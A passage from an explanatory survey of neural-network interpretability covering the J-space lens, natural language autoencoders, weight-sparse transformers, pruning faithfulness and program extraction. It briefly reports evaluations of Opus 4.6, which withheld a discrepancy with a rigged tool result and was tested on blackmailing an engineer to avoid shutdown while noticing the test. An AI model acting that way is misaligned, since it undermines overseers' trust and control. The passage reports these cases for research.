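| The rest of that direction | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The part of the direction inside the J-space accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variation but had most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest of the direction works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic also reports that Claude could still converse normally without its J-space but lost its more complex abilities. Someone who reads only the J-space would therefore miss most of the model's routine computation.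 The lens also works poorly for concepts that take more than one token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness partly inspired the study, note that the 25 or so words active at once often overlap in meaning and seem to express only about six distinct ideas. The collection also includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open model, which matters because people outside Anthropic can't examine the activations of Claude models.

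### When one opaque system explains another

A natural language autoencoder uses two large networks that nobody understands to describe a third. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box and warn that it could infer things that the activations don't contain. Researchers could use another model to explain the verbalizer, but then they would have to explain that model too. The objection applies less to the Jacobian lens, which adds only a matrix with a published definition to the model. But a person still has to decide what to conclude about the model from a list such as "fake, fraud, fictional".

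People can sometimes check an answer without understanding the system that produced it. If an unfamiliar machine factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can check the result by multiplying. Interpretations are harder to check, but they imply predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

| Check | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changes the rhyme | The change may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself |
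| Planted fact | An agent finds the motive that researchers planted | Real faults may be harder to find |
| New cases | A label predicts which new images activate a neuron | The new images may be too easy to tell apart |

These checks work best when they don't rely on the same kind of AI system as the explanation. Suppose an explainer writes wrong labels 10% of the time and a judge accepts 10% of wrong labels. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of all labels are both wrong and accepted. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the explainer, the figure could be as high as 10%. In the work on natural language autoencoders, Claude models wrote the summaries for the initial training, served as the verbalizer, judged whether its statements were true and graded the agent's reports.

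To check the automatic judge, two of the researchers read 186 of the verbalizer's texts and agreed with it 97% of the time about whether a text referred to a test. This shows that the judge classified the texts reliably, but not that the texts correctly described Opus 4.6.

A person may learn very little about how a network works even from an accurate label. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The label "full stops" is accurate in both cases. Faster labelling doesn't solve the hardest problems, which Atkinson and Feucht conclude are conceptual, because researchers don't know which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take.

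A person can learn more by using an opaque system to decide where to look and a more transparent one to check. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and later relied on that answer. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends in 91" were active before the tool ran and outweighed a feature for "ends in 92". A person can therefore accept this account without trusting the verbalizer, although the graph has gaps of its own.

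Checks like these apply only to what is in the explainer's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information, such as the trigger for a planted fault, may be in a form that no verbalizer can express. The verbalizer can also miss what the model writes openly. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The 50 sampled tokens often fell outside that passage, and even at tokens right next to it, the verbalizer's text didn't mention a test.

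## Building networks that are easier to read

The methods described so far analyze networks that have already been trained. Researchers can also change the network itself to make it easier to interpret.

### Training with few connections

In Qwen3-32B, every neuron reads all 5,120 entries of the residual stream and writes to all of them. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers without most of these connections, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The models predict Python code and have a design close to GPT-2's. Training starts with all the weights. After every step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, and it gradually reduces the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

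One table in these models isn't sparse. For each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, it adjusts the score of every possible next token, much like the "followers" table in the twenty-line program. It has about 4.2 million entries, but a reader knows what each one stands for. Because this table stores which tokens often follow which, the sparse weights don't have to.

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. They fixed nodes outside the circuit at their average activation. They then counted the circuit's nodes, such as neurons and the entries that a layer reads or writes, and its edges, the nonzero weights between nodes. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model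 (one with nearly all its weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed the circuits and kept everything else, the models did badly on the tasks.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text that begins with a single or double quotation mark must end with the same mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges chooses the correct closing mark.

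One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, with a positive activation for either kind of opening mark. A second neuron in that layer distinguishes the two kinds, with a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query is about the same whatever the last token is, so the head always attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

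This account has no error terms or unexplained attention pattern, unlike the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two neurons and the head's key and value have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, whereas a single neuron in a dense model can have thousands. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of one researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple.

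### Counting brackets

The second circuit decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. With $n$ open brackets among $T$ tokens, the average is proportional to

$$d = \frac{n}{T}$$

This method can make a long nested list look less nested than a short simple one. A list inside another list has two open brackets, which gives 0.1 after 20 tokens but only 0.025 after 80, while a simple list with one open bracket gives 0.05 after 20 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the complete model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake. The researchers also got the sparse model to close a simple list twice by putting unmatched open brackets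 in a comment before it.

These predictions are more convincing than the circuit's small size because the researchers learned something new about the whole model from them. By contrast, listing the neurons' rules for subtraction in Llama3-8B did little to explain which problems the model got wrong.

But this circuit is much harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text.

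### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Removing most of a network can leave a circuit that does the task in a way the full network doesn't. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple English stories and looked for circuits for three tasks. On two tasks, the circuits were smaller than those in a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, only some of the circuits were smaller, and the difference was less.

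Drori then turned one of the tasks into nonsense. The original task was to continue a phrase like "when Leo ran," with "he" or "she". In the new version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that got more than 95% of cases right. This circuit had about 30 nodes, while the original task needed about 10.

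Another task used phrases like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people in the examples used for pruning always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it didn't rely on this trick. Pruning often produced a circuit that got almost all of those cases wrong.

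Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. Most of these experiments set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition recommends the harder test that Bushnaq and colleagues use, which leaves in random or deliberately harmful selections of the nodes outside the circuit.

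### Explaining one weight at a time

A different check avoids pruning altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as this one for a letter or word that follows a quotation mark:

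```python
tokens[pos-1] == '"' and tokens[pos].isalpha()
```

To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function returned true. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it in those places lowers the loss again by 0.0008. The function's recovery is then 0.8. Restoring the weight everywhere else should make little difference, and the share of the loss this recovers is called the inverse. The function's score is

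$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1-\text{inverse})$$

and it passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, "always" would be a perfect description of every weight.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | On one new text | Reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python | 37% | 35% | 15% |
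| Sparse model trained on stories | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and its advantage is largest on the strictest test, but 85% of the remaining weights in the best model still have no reliable short description. Many of these weights hardly affect the loss individually, but even among weights with large effects, only about a quarter have one. These descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, so a researcher still has to find out what it contributes.

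### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is mainly because modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, while the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

Sparsity also makes a model less capable if its total size stays the same. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had a lower loss and smaller circuits. But the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a forum comment, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the expense "a terrible cost" and says needing to train special models was a downside the team accepted to get clean circuits.

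### Connecting sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention step and each MLP. They trained for good predictions even when one model began processing a text and the other finished.

The researchers tested the bridges by changing a part of the sparse model that tracks whether a quotation mark is single or double, then translating that change for a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one was correct. A second edit, meant to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True` (which needs a colon after it), worked less well. The researchers picked both parts by hand, so the tests show that a sparse model can help locate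 something in a dense one, but not that it explains the dense model in general.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They split each weight matrix of an existing model into two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads a few entries and writes to a few others. Software chooses the two matrices so that they give nearly the same outputs as $W$ on a sample of text. The method needed less than 1% as much data as transcoders that imitated the model equally well, and its circuits typically had fewer connections. In GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, but then had to adjust the nonzero numbers to stop errors from building up. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, they replaced one matrix.

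This makes sparse circuits much easier to obtain. However, the units still read and write the entries of the original model, and a short list of connections is of limited use if nobody knows what those entries represent.

An option that takes less compute is to limit how many neurons can be active at once, without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories. In their main model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active on each token. Using descriptions of its neurons to tell texts that activated them from other texts gave the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

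The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons, so readability still had a price. From 35 models, the researchers estimated how the loss depends on the width $M$ of the layers and the number $K$ of active neurons:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

If $K$ falls from 64 to 8, layers must be about 2.3 times as wide ($8^{0.015/0.038}$) to keep the same loss. That increase is small compared with a factor of 100, but the figure applies to simple stories, and each neuron still connects to the whole residual stream.

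Retraining may also be less necessary than it once seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary language models are as sparse when described with neurons as with sparse-autoencoder features. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, an ordinary model may already have many of the readable parts that special training is supposed to produce.

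### Compiling a program into a network

Programmers can also write a procedure first and turn it into weights. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced a small programming language for this kind of procedure, called RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations correspond to things that a transformer can do. This RASP program computes the same kind of average as the bracket circuit:

```text
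is_open = (tokens == "[")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
depth = aggregate(so_far, is_open)
```

The first line marks each open bracket with 1 and everything else with 0. This uses only one position at a time, so an MLP can do it. The second and third lines describe an attention head. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages their marks. For the four tokens `[`, `a`, `[` and `b`, the results are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2.

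In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without any training. It gives each variable its own entries in the residual stream, then calculates weights that make the attention heads and MLPs read and write the correct entries.

Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretation methods because researchers already know how these networks work. If a method reports that the head in this example looks for commas, it is wrong. Researchers could count the wrong connections in CircuitLasso's results only because they already knew the circuits.

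A compiled network is much tidier than a trained one. It has no leftover noise or accidental duplicates, and its variables don't overlap unless someone compresses it afterwards, as Lindner and colleagues did in one experiment. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that its weights are readable because of the compiler, not training. A method may therefore work on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones, though failing on compiled networks is a serious problem. Tracr also can't produce a language model unless somebody can write the program for one.

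Korznikov and colleagues suggest their sparse model as a more realistic test, since it learned from text but has units that researchers can list. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one of its layers and compared the results with what the layer's neurons output. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 means an exact match. They also trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons combined the work of about 150 sparse neurons. This test assumes that the sparse model's neurons are the right units to find, which the 87% score supports but doesn't prove.

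### Training a network that converts into code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) combined training with RASP's readable structure. They restricted a transformer so that each attention head and MLP reads particular variables and writes its result to a new one. An attention head can learn only simple rules for which position to attend to. These rules are discrete, but training adjusts numbers in small steps, so the network starts with a mixture of possible rules and gradually settles on one. Software then converts the finished network into Python.

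The program behaves exactly like the network, so nobody has to ask whether it describes the network faithfully. People can also run it in an ordinary debugger. The researchers trained such networks on tasks such as sorting lists, matching brackets and finding names in text. The networks worked well on short inputs but became harder to train as inputs got longer.

Code from a network isn't necessarily easy to understand, even when it is exact. Here is a made-up example of what a head that reverses a list of four words might become:

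```python
def rule_0(a, b):
    if a == 0: return b == 3
    if a == 1: return b == 2
    if a == 2: return b == 1
    if a == 3: return b == 0
```

A programmer would write `b == 3 - a` and name the function something like "opposite_position". The version above lists every case and has no rule for a fifth word. The reader also has to work out its purpose, as with the late-fee function without its names.

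### Extracting a program from an ordinary network

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) started with networks that had no such restrictions. Their method, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, the type ARC studied. Barez and colleagues trace this idea back to the early 1990s, when researchers first extracted simple machines with a fixed set of states from recurrent networks.

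Suppose a network learns to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at every step, starting from the right. It has to remember whether to carry a 1. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task, then simplifies its activations without changing what it does. Next, it checks whether the activations fall into separate groups or onto a regular grid. In this example there might be two groups, one for "carry 0" and one for "carry 1". MIPS replaces them with whole numbers and makes a table of what the network does in each state. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as a Python program. For binary addition, the result could look like this:

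```python
def add(first, second):
    carry, answer = 0, []
    for a, b in zip(first, second):
        total = a + b + carry
        answer.append(total % 2)
        carry = int(total > 1)
    return answer
```

Michaud and colleagues tried the method on 62 tasks and compared it with GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks without access to the networks.

| | GPT-4 succeeded | GPT-4 failed |
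|---|---|---|
| MIPS succeeded | 19 tasks | 13 tasks |
| MIPS failed | 11 tasks | 19 tasks |

The 13 tasks in the top right show that a network can contain a procedure that a capable language model doesn't find by itself. But MIPS failed on half of the tasks, although all of them were simple enough for a small network to learn. It needs activations that correspond to a manageable set of whole numbers and a rule short enough to find by searching. A network that uses continuous quantities, or combines its states in a complicated way, may not meet these conditions. A language model also has far more activations at each step, and nobody has shown that they reduce to a short table of states.

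Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also extracted code, in the form of Python functions, from trained sparse transformers. These functions cover larger networks than MIPS can handle, but they don't combine into a program that could perform the network's task.

### Would an enormous program help?

The main objection to all this work is that a large network may have no short description, so a program extracted from one would either leave out much of what the network has learned or be enormous. If a sparse version of Qwen3-32B kept 1 weight in 1,000, and each remaining weight needed a three-line function, the program would be about 98 million lines long. The real total would probably be higher, because a sparse model of that size would be less capable than the original.

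One reply is that programmers already work with code too long to read in full, by searching for the function they need and testing it separately. A very long program with good names and clear boundaries between its parts would still be easier to work with than 32.8 billion numbers.

The strongest part of this reply is that an extracted program can be tested. Anyone can run it and the original network on a million inputs and see where they differ, without reading either. If the program does well enough, people can use it instead of the network, and whether the two work the same way no longer matters. Replacing the network like this is realistic for binary addition, but so far not for anything close to a language model.

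Searching is harder because extraction doesn't supply the names. Language models can suggest some, but many will be wrong, as they are for neurons. The program also may not have clear boundaries. The quotation-mark circuit has 41 edges to check, and the bracket circuit has 1,500 when the parts omitted from its description are included, though both circuits perform very simple tasks. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Leo Gao's forum post about the paper (2025), asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

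Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They suggest two less ambitious uses for sparse models. One is to train a sparse model with bridges on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The other is to build a series of readable models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. If the same kinds of circuit appear throughout the series, researchers would have a better idea of what to look for in the models people use.
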